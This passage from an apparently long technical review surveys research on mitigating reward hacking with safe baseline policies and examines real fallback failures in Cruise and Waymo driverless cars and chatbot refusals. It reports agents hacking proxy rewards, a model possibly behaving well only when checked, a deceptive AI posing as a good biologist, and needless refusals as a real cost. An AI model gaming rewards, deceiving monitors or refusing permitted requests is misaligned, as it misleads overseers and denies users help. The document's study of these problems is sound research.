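- In the diabetes simulator, the proxy puts the cost of insulin first and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- In chatbot training, a small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one stands in for the truth.
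- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered.

They trained each policy five times and reported the median true reward at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher numbers are better, and traffic and diabetes scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on situations | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
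|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.34 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −58.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | – | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Removing the penalty was disastrous in every task. The action penalty prevented this but brought essentially no improvement over the base policy in the pandemic and diabetes tasks. The occupancy penalty did much better in both. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two penalties are the same, so only the choice of divergence matters. Chi-squared divergence scored slightly higher than KL and varied less between runs.

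Laidlaw and colleagues say that occupancy penalties consistently outperform action penalties, which slightly overstates these results. In traffic, the KL penalty on situations had a median of −1.34 but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of the five runs performed very badly. A chi-squared penalty on situations alone reached only −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

The pandemic task also shows how much a weak base policy can limit the agent. Training on the true reward improves on the base policy by 9.6 points, but the best penalized policy improves on it by only 2. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, the best penalized policies achieve about 85% of the possible gain.

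### Optimizing against every correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the same definition into explicit pessimism. Their hypotheses are all the rewards that have correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and their agent maximizes the worst case. They fix the average of every hypothesis under the reference policy to the same number, so the reference policy is also the zero point. In the notation above, the worst case is

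t ≥ r p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

This bound comes from splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. The proxy gain uses up part of the policy's movement, which leaves less for an adversary to exploit. In the example with r = 0.6, the guarantee for the smaller movement rises from 0.2 to 0.23, and the possible loss for the larger one falls from 1 to 0.79. But the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so Liu and colleagues can guarantee a larger improvement only for policies that the earlier bound already guaranteed would improve.

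In situations that the reference policy does not visit, the correlation does not restrict the reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. In principle, this keeps the agent out of those situations. However, the algorithms have to estimate how far the learned policy has moved from the reference policy by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. Liu and colleagues found that policies from Laidlaw and colleagues' method still entered some unvisited situations because the discriminator had too little training. Training it for longer reduced this considerably.

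In versions of the same five environments, with five runs each, the new method had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and remained competitive on true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, the policies were also evaluated on 1,000 possible rewards drawn at each level of correlation. The reference policy had the lowest average at every level, and the new method had the highest average and lowest variance over a wide range of levels. In the chatbot task, an ensemble of reward models improved only a little on the reference policy, and its worst-case return was lower than the new method's.

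Two choices in the evaluation limit these results. First, Liu and colleagues excluded from a policy's worst-case return any trajectories that entered situations the reference policy had never visited, and reported separately how often this happened. Including these trajectories would have left the return with no lower limit, but the guarantee fails in these situations. Liu and colleagues detected no such situations in the pandemic and diabetes tasks, though they acknowledge that the discriminator may have missed them. Second, the designer has to choose r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to do this, and the values they selected range from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes.

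### Using a weak reference for comparison

Both of these methods still need a reasonably good reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, design a method for cases where no such policy is available. They train a policy on the proxy reward and ask people to compare its trajectories with those of a suboptimal reference policy. A network then learns a correction to the proxy from these judgements, and the process repeats.

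If people prefer the reference trajectory but the proxy doesn't give it a higher reward, a correction can either raise the reward for that trajectory or lower the reward for the other one. The method favours lowering the other reward, because reward hacking usually happens when a proxy gives some behaviour too much reward. In the traffic example, it would lower the reward for blocking a ramp and leave the reward for ordinary driving unchanged.

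Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method uses the reference policy as a point of comparison for another policy, and the final policy can move as far from the reference as the corrected reward allows. The reference policy's weaknesses therefore matter less, but people now have to notice what is wrong with the policy it is compared with.

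The method also has to run the flawed policy to collect trajectories for comparison. This is harmless in a simulator, but a government couldn't try out a bad lockdown policy on its population to learn whether people preferred the old one.

### Dropping the KL penalty

In language models, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, ask whether a sufficiently pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary. They first train an ordinary reward model on human comparisons. They then fine-tune it with a method called PET, which looks for the reward r that minimizes

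V_r(best of n) − V_r(π_ref) + β × (prediction error on the comparisons).

Here V_r is the average score under r, and π_ref is a model trained to imitate the answers in the data. "Best of n" means generating n answers and keeping the one that r scores highest. The fine-tuning therefore lowers the scores of answers selected this way, relative to ordinary answers, unless the human comparisons support the high scores.

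They tested this on summaries of online posts, using models with a billion parameters and n = 64. A larger language model judged whether each system's summary was better than one written by a person. It preferred the starting model's summary 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
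| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a terrible summarizer, while the pessimistic one produced a good one. The good summarizer's KL divergence from the reference was 114, so a policy can move very far from its reference and still write good summaries. The heavy-tail theorem shows that a policy can also go wrong while staying very close to its reference. The pessimistic model without a penalty scored only 0.6 points higher than the standard recipe of an ordinary reward model with a penalty, and Xu and colleagues give no error bars for the comparison. The gap was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic model scored 98.3 out of 100 and the standard recipe scored 91.8.

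PET still uses a baseline. The reference model is the zero point in PET's formula, and it also generates the 64 answers that PET learns to score pessimistically. If the reference model had a bad habit, fine-tuning would tend to raise the scores of answers with that habit, and only the human comparisons could counteract this.

The theorem for PET also doesn't cover the unpenalized policy that performed so well. It guarantees that choosing the best of n answers under the pessimistic reward does about as well as choosing them under any other reward, if the data cover the result. Choosing from 64 answers can make any answer at most 64 times likelier than it was under the sampling model, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/64. The KL divergence from the sampling model is then at most ln 64, or about 4.2 nats. Xu and colleagues measured the divergence of 114 against the reference,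 which is the same model run at a lower temperature, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. But the unpenalized policy is clearly far outside the range where the theorem applies, and the evidence that it worked comes only from experiments on two tasks.

### Caution when choosing among answers

Best-of-n selection causes overoptimization even without training, because a larger set of answers is more likely to include one that the reward model scores too highly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce the scores of unusual answers to prevent this. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unlike those the network was trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

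They generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained the predictor only on the model's answers to GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains other kinds of reasoning problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples, averaged over three resampled runs.

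| How the method chooses | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Caution alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination gains almost 10 points at 512 samples and loses only 1.5 points from its peak. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A short, correct answer in the requested format went from 976th to first.

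On the two harder sets, caution worked best when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward model and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error. The reward model was so unreliable on those sets that giving its scores any weight made the results worse. All the benefit came from preferring answers that resembled the base model's usual output.

The baseline therefore consists of both the model that generates the candidates and the data that define a typical answer. Preferring typical answers removes strange mistakes if the base model usually gives correct answers in the right format. But if the model usually flatters the user, an honest criticism could be atypical, and the same caution would lower its ranking.

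Yu and colleagues found that larger predictors had about half the error of smaller ones on typical answers, but gave lower accuracy at 512 samples (78.4% to 80.2%, versus 81.3% to 82.2%). They think the larger networks also learned to predict unusual answers, which makes the error a poor way to detect them. When they replaced the reward model's representation with that of a random network, accuracy was at most 74.9%. The method therefore depends on the reward model even when it doesn't use the scores, because the reward model's representation determines which answers look unusual.

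### Faults that the tests leave out

Researchers need a reward they trust to score each of these experiments, but designers of real systems usually have no such reward. Some of the experiments also use it for more than scoring. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method, which Liu and colleagues point out is impossible when the true reward is unknown. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward is itself a learned model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

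The baselines are also benign. They include softened versions of a good helicopter pilot, a model of ordinary human driving, and language models that imitate reasonable answers. Some are weak, but at the task the reward measures, so a better policy gets a higher score. A harmful baseline could do well on the recorded reward while causing damage that nobody recorded. The random problems don't reproduce this, because they only make the baseline slower to reach a goal. Syed and Schapire's deliberately dangerous driver comes closer, but the designer had already told the apprentice that collisions were bad.

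None of the language-model studies compares good and bad reference models. Xu and colleagues used the same reference model for every method, and Yu and colleagues got all their main results from a single base model. A more informative test would plant a known fault in the reference model, such as agreeing with users' mistakes, and use a proxy reward that doesn't account for it. Researchers could then train with a KL penalty, with PET and with no protection, and measure how much of the fault remains in each case. To test caution, they could train the predictor on the faulty model's answers and check whether it penalizes honest answers.

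Detecting rare disasters would also take many more runs. If a method fails in none of five runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. With a thousand runs, as in the helicopter task, that limit drops to 0.3%, which would still be far too high for a system that makes thousands of irreversible decisions a day.

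## Deployed systems whose fallback caused harm

Driverless cars and chatbots use default actions every day, and some of those actions have caused harm. None of these systems runs the algorithms in the theorems. Engineers write a driverless taxi's rules for stopping by hand, and the taxi doesn't compute a worst case over reward hypotheses before it pulls over. But the companies assume, as many of the proofs do, that some default action is safe when the system can't be trusted to carry on. In real traffic, that assumption has to hold in conditions that simulations mostly leave out, such as a thousand cars needing help at once or a person already lying under the wheels.

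### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car can't or shouldn't continue its trip, it is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition" to reduce the risk of a crash. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for these cars, used to define this as a low-risk operating condition that the car automatically enters if its driving system fails or a human driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. The DMV's revised *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition".

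The new definition describes the car's behavior in more detail but guarantees less about the result. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition" doesn't guarantee minimal risk, and that the engineering standard behind the term excludes safety from its scope. The definition also mentions only crashes, so a car could satisfy it by stopping in front of an ambulance or on top of someone it has already hit.

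Stopping can also mean several different manoeuvres. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, ranked its cars' malfunctions on a five-step scale, according to an investigation report it filed with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Degraded state | What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Completes the trip under stricter limits, then returns for repair |
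| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually while steering away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Separate rules covered collisions, and the response depended on what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. The fallback therefore relied on the car perceiving its situation correctly to pick the right way of stopping, and perception is likely to be poor in a crash.

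### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began to cross on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

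Most of what is known about the next few seconds comes from the report Cruise filed. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the main part, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that the report presents Cruise in the best possible light, which makes its unflattering details more believable.

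| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian. The Cruise car is travelling at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres in front of the car |
| −0.25 | The car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
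| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the motion |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotation puts the car in a degraded state, and it begins to stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Exponent and Koopman judge the first impact differently. Exponent calculates that the car could have avoided her completely only by issuing the brake command the moment she landed, which no ordinary driver would have managed. Koopman replies that a computer could have reacted that fast. He also criticizes the car for accelerating the whole time she was crossing its lane and for ignoring the collision next to it. They agree about what came afterwards. Exponent says an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

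### Why the car moved

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The car moved because it applied its rules to two pieces of wrong information.

The software used the positions of nearby objects just before the impact to work out where the car had been struck. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with lasers, could barely detect the pedestrian at such close range and picked up only one raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. Its response to a side collision was to pull into the outermost lane and stop there, whereas a frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop.

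The car was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software didn't classify the spot as a place to stop, and the car drove on.

Failing to recognize her as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the collision rules treated everything that wasn't a vehicle as if it might be a person. The rules were therefore pessimistic about what the car had hit, but they relied on a single estimate of where it had hit her. If the software had allowed for both a side and a frontal impact and taken the worst case, it would have kept the car still, because moving after a frontal impact can kill someone, while staying put after a side impact blocks a lane for a few minutes.

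The crash is better evidence against treating "pull over and stop" as safe in every situation than against emergency stops, since an emergency stop would have prevented the dragging. Pulling over is a sensible default for a car with a faulty sensor in ordinary traffic, but it requires the car to move, and any movement was dangerous for this pedestrian.

Another fallback limited the harm. Once the wheels had turned by different amounts for long enough, the car entered a degraded state and stopped, although the software had still not detected that anyone was underneath. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres, so this crude rule may have spared her as much as 24 metres.

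### Help that came too late

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to the car's video and audio within five seconds of the impact. One later recalled seeing the pedestrian flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. The car had set off again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so nobody could have answered in time. The theorems about asking for help exclude such delays by assuming that the mentor acts before anything else can happen.

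Koopman argues that a car should wait for remote staff after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that Cruise's engineers might have chosen otherwise because the company had faced intense criticism when its cars stalled in the street and obstructed traffic. If that criticism did influence the design, an attempt to fix one harmful fallback, stopping in the street, helped create another.

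The right action also changed during the emergency. When rescuers arrived about eight minutes after the crash, they told the remote staff to keep the car where it was until they had freed the pedestrian. If the car had moved again to clear the lane at that point, it could have injured her further.

The contractors' knowledge took hours to reach the people running Cruise's response in San Francisco. The first company-wide message about the dragging went out at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise's initial meetings with state and federal regulators later that day, but nobody pointed it out in those meetings. According to the law firm, Cruise meant to show a full video instead of describing the dragging, and poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead. Journalists saw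 only a shorter video that left out the second movement.

This matters for judging fallbacks as well as Cruise. In a recording that ends at 1.78 seconds, the car brakes hard and stops, and the fallback looks like it worked as designed. Cruise also described the accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. That figure is very little evidence about whether pulling over after hitting someone is safe, because the cars had hardly ever had to do it.

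The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had failed to disclose the dragging. In early November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) lists other consequences, including the chief executive's resignation, the dismissal of nine executives and the loss of 24% of the workforce.

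### A thousand cautious cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers lost power at one point. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars were designed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but occasionally asked remote staff to confirm that they were making the safest choice. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. During this larger power cut, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited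 so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

Waymo doesn't say how many requests it received, how many people were answering them or how long the cars waited. Such a system can fail abruptly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose ten people can each answer two requests a minute. If 15 requests arrive every minute, the staff keep up. If 30 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then waits ten minutes. The stationary cars also block other traffic, including people who might have come to move them.

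Staffing for the average would not have helped. Suppose 1,000 cars each need assistance 1% of the time. If they need it for unrelated reasons, about ten cars are waiting at any moment, and very rarely more than 25. If they all need it for the same reason, such as a power cut, there may be no requests 99% of the time and 1,000 at once for the other 1%. The total amount of help needed is the same, so a theorem that limits only the total number of questions gives the same guarantee in both cases.

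When a car asks for confirmation at a junction, the delay is short only if few other cars are asking. A designer who tests cars individually will never see many ask at once, so asking will look like the cautious choice, with a short delay as the worst outcome.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. This is plausible, but it comes from the company whose cars were in the way. Waymo doesn't estimate how much of the congestion its cars caused, and it doesn't mention any injuries. The harm was delay, which is much less serious than what happened to the pedestrian in 2023, but could become serious if it held up fire engines.

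### What Waymo changed

As the power cut continued and officials asked residents to stay off the roads, Waymo suspended its service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Waymo says this kept them from obstructing emergency vehicles at the height of the recovery. California's definition of a minimal risk condition might cover a taxi stopped in a traffic lane as well as one parked at the kerb, even though the taxi in the lane is in the way of other vehicles.

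The company also began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This reduces the load on remote staff because the cars send them fewer requests. It doesn't make waiting in the road safer, and it shifts some of the risk to the cars' own decisions at junctions.

The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars' judgement is good. But even if the cars had made every crossing without human help or failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 at the usual 95% confidence level. Some crossings presumably followed a human confirmation, so the evidence for cars acting alone is weaker than that. However, a failure at a four-way stop usually happens at low speed.

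Koopman and Missy Cummings, another specialist in automated vehicle safety, wanted operators to meet additional permit requirements once their fleets passed a certain size, according to the Reuters article *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). This would take into account that a fallback's safety depends on how many vehicles use it. Koopman warned that the same failure during an earthquake would have been a real problem. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, damage roads and disrupt mobile networks at the same time, so the cars would need remote help more often and have more trouble requesting it.

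### California's new rules

California adopted new regulations for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The department had published its first draft a year earlier, so they were not simply a reaction to the power cut, but several of them deal with vehicles that stop in bad places. As California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains:

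- Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message.
- The department can limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it operates, when public safety requires it.

Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* records that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026.

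The rule about leaving an area treats a stationary car as a possible hazard, a significant change from assuming that a stopped car is safe. It also assumes that the car can move and that messages can get through. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency crews. The department's summary mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for its own remote staff, although those waits were the problem in December.

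The rules also distinguish a remote driver, who can steer and brake, from a remote assistant, who can't drive the car but can give it information or advice, or command it to reach a minimal risk condition. The mentor in the theorems takes over and chooses the action, so a remote assistant is a weaker fallback than the one the proofs rely on. If the car's model of its surroundings is wrong, advice may not be enough.

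Changes to record-keeping may matter more than any of these limits. Companies previously had to report every "disengagement", meaning any time the automated system was switched off during testing, even as a precaution. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that these reports gave little insight into safety. Companies must now report immobilized driverless vehicles and system failures that make a test driver take over. Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company applying for its first permit to run a commercial service with fully driverless cars must include the previous year's immobilizations in its application.

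These records could help correct a bias in the evidence. The crash and the power cut became well known because something went wrong, while a car that stops safely with a faulty sensor rarely makes the news. We can't tell from either case how often stopping prevents a collision. With counts of immobilizations and miles driven, and enough detail about each immobilization, regulators could begin to compare the stops that caused trouble with those that didn't.

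### Refusal as a default action

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of stopping is refusing to answer. Anthropic discusses this in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These restrict only what Claude itself does, so refusing is a null action that complies with all of them at once. But the constitution also says that refusal is not automatically safe in other respects, and it treats failing to help as a real downside.

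These two positions are consistent. Doing nothing always satisfies a rule that only forbids certain actions, but it doesn't necessarily leave the user better off. Similarly, a medical system that withholds every treatment causes no harm if the default is no treatment.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, and ten of them want to hurt someone. Refusing every request denies an answer to 9,990 people with honest reasons. Refusing is better only if answering one malicious request does more than 999 times as much harm as refusing an honest one. Detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands could easily do that much harm. But refusing to repeat a warning printed on the painkiller's packet prevents almost no harm, because the ten can read it there.

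A test that counts only harmful answers misses needless refusals, so a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Developers also need to count how often the chatbot refuses requests that deserve an answer. Cohen and colleagues' agent exploited a similarly narrow measure when it learned to play the role of a teacher by saying nothing.

As with the taxis, the harm depends on how many people rely on the same default. A customer whose pharmacist declines to answer a question can ask another pharmacist, who may judge it differently. But if training makes a widely used model too cautious about a subject, everyone who asks it about that subject is likely to be refused. If a new version wrongly refuses 1% of urgent medical questions, it leaves 10,000 out of every million unanswered, and asking the same chatbot again may not help.

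Refusal is also more dangerous when harm is already under way. Someone who asks about a painkiller out of curiosity loses little if the chatbot declines, but a parent whose child has just swallowed a handful of tablets loses time and may not know whom else to ask. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should still refer people to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk, even if a business using Claude has restricted the subjects it may discuss.

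## Arguments over whether the baseline relocates the alignment problem

Cruise's engineers had to decide in advance that pulling over after a side collision was safe, and Anthropic had to decide when refusing does more harm than answering. A designer who could make every judgement of this kind correctly could have written a correct reward function in the first place. This suggests a general argument against relying on baselines:

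1. Calling a baseline safe takes a judgement of value, which is what the designer was missing.
2. A baseline weak enough to trust almost never produces the plans that would make the system useful.
3. Optimizing beyond the baseline to reach those plans uses up the guarantee.

If all of this is true, choosing a baseline moves the alignment problem without making it smaller. Each premise is partly true, but how much each one matters depends on quantities that designers can sometimes measure.

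### Judging a policy and specifying a value function

Records of behaviour can't replace value judgements. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) describes Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result from 2018 that observing an agent can't reveal both its preferences and how rational it is unless the observer makes normative assumptions. If a doctor keeps prescribing a drug that does little good, an observer can't tell from the records alone whether she values something they omit or is making a mistake.

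But judging a policy is much less demanding than specifying a value function. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate a value function has to be. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes a test of similarity to the human value function f, and then let the agent optimize g. The simplest version has finitely many states of the world, and g passes if it differs from f in at most a fraction β of them. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives average human value down to that of the worst state.

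If people value some states more than others but consider none perfect, a catastrophic g can pass the test whenever β is at least 1/|X|, where |X| is the number of states. One wrong state is enough, because the optimizer seeks out whichever state g ranks highest. (If people do consider some states perfect, the test can be a little looser, since a catastrophic g usually has to be wrong about all of those as well.)

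One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only one at 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which train, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. An agent could agree with people about the first three settings but value the crash at 1, and so cause it every time. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an agent is sure to be safe only if it has the right value for every one.

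Suppose a human signaller chooses the crash setting once in 100,000 times. An error in a fixed policy matters in proportion to how often the policy makes it, whereas an error in a value function can matter however rare the state is. This difference is the best reason to think that a baseline makes the problem smaller. The designer only has to recognize whether the outcomes the policy actually produces are tolerable, rather than rank every possible outcome.

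Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure the difficulty of specifying values in bits. They ask how much information about the true reward r* a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximize it, and prove that

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V†, v).

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over environments, that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. Performance below V† counts as catastrophic. The value v is the average true reward when the agent maximizes a reward unrelated to r*, plus half a standard deviation. The KL divergence is between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities V† and v.

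If V† is 0.5, v is 2^(−1,000,000) and p is one in a million, the proxy needs about 500 billion bits, or 62 gigabytes, of information about the designer's values. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far larger. But the result depends heavily on v. If v were 1%, the proxy would need only 2.3 million bits, about 0.3 megabytes. The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, which is still much less generalization than people expect from a reward model.

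In their model, a baseline is a policy that needs no information about r*, such as a neural network with random weights. They assume that it is useless but benign. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over, and a coding agent that does nothing at a power company leaves the staff running the grid as before. The designer still has to check this assumption, but that means judging one policy instead of billions of outcomes. The assumption can also be false, since random steering on a motorway would kill people.

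### Certifying a baseline by trial

One way to check a baseline is to run it many times and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

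Selecting the baseline's best-scoring outputs weakens the safety evidence from testing the baseline. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can make an action up to 100 times more likely than it was under the baseline, so even if the baseline completes 30,000 trials without a failure, the quantilizer's failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

| Clean trials of the baseline | Limit on the baseline's failure rate | Limit when selecting the top 10% | Limit when selecting the top 1% |
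|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

If a person needs one minute to check each trial, a large company could afford to check 30,000 trials, which would take 500 hours, or three million, which would take 50,000 hours (about 25 years of full-time work).

Testing the quantilizer directly takes less checking, because 300 clean runs also give a limit of 1%. But that means running the riskier system, and the result applies only to the utility function tested, whereas certifying the baseline gives a limit that holds for any utility function.

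The arithmetic fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 answers to each of 100 prompts, and whether the model fails depends only on the prompt. Then there are only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3%, which is too high to guarantee anything after selecting the top 1%. The limit also depends on reviewers catching failures. If they miss half of all failures at random, it doubles to 6/n, and if they share a blind spot for one kind of failure, no number of trials will reveal it.

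Conditions must also stay the same between the test and real use. Cruise's long driving record, for example, was little evidence about what its cars would do after hitting a pedestrian. A month of trials can't reveal a side effect that appears after ten years. Retraining a model produces a new policy, which needs a new test. A model that can recognize a test might behave well only while people are checking. The system's own actions can also change conditions. If its selected outputs lead to situations the baseline rarely encountered, the baseline's clean record is weak evidence about what happens next.

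### Whether the baseline contains useful plans

A policy with little ability is unlikely to do much good or much harm. A person picked at random probably won't take over a country or solve an open problem in quantum chemistry. The important comparison is between the policy's probability of doing much good and its probability of doing much harm.

Let u be the probability that the baseline produces a useful plan, and k the probability that it produces a catastrophic one. To produce useful plans most of the time, a quantilizer needs q to be about u or less, which raises its limit on the probability of catastrophe to at least k/u. If u is one in 10,000 and k is one in a million, that limit is 1%. If both are one in a million, it is 100%. The second premise is therefore right when useful plans are about as rare as catastrophes, but not when catastrophes are far rarer. Telling these cases apart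 can take many trials, since showing that k is below one in a million requires three million trials without a catastrophe.

Designers can't write down a distribution of safe human actions, so they might train a generative model on human writing instead. They could then prompt it with a text in which a good person attempts the task. This can go wrong in several ways:

- The prompt also fits people who wrongly consider themselves good.
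- Asking for an exceptionally able biologist makes brilliant inventions likelier, including ones that accidentally make pandemics easier to engineer.
- With strong selection, the highest-scoring text may be one in which a deceptive AI plays the part of a good biologist.

A sceptic can argue that quantilizers add little to generative models, because sampling the model once gives ordinary human work and stronger selection moves away from the outputs that made the model trustworthy. A defender can reply that quantilizers should be compared with an agent that maximizes utility directly. A quantilizer is safer than that agent if the training distribution is safe and the task needs only light filtering.

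These positions are compatible because the defence depends on a safe training distribution. If that distribution is unsafe, no value of q can fix it, since even q = 1 only copies the model. The distribution's contents may therefore matter more than the exact trade-off between usefulness and safety.

### What limited optimization can secure

The third premise is too strong if taken literally, because some optimization beyond the baseline can help even when the proxy is poor. Marklund and colleagues prove this in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. Their baseline is a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies, and they maximize λ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from that mixture. However few bits the designer can provide about r*, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ give a higher average value than the baseline. The proof requires only some chance that the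 policies in the mixture differ in true value.

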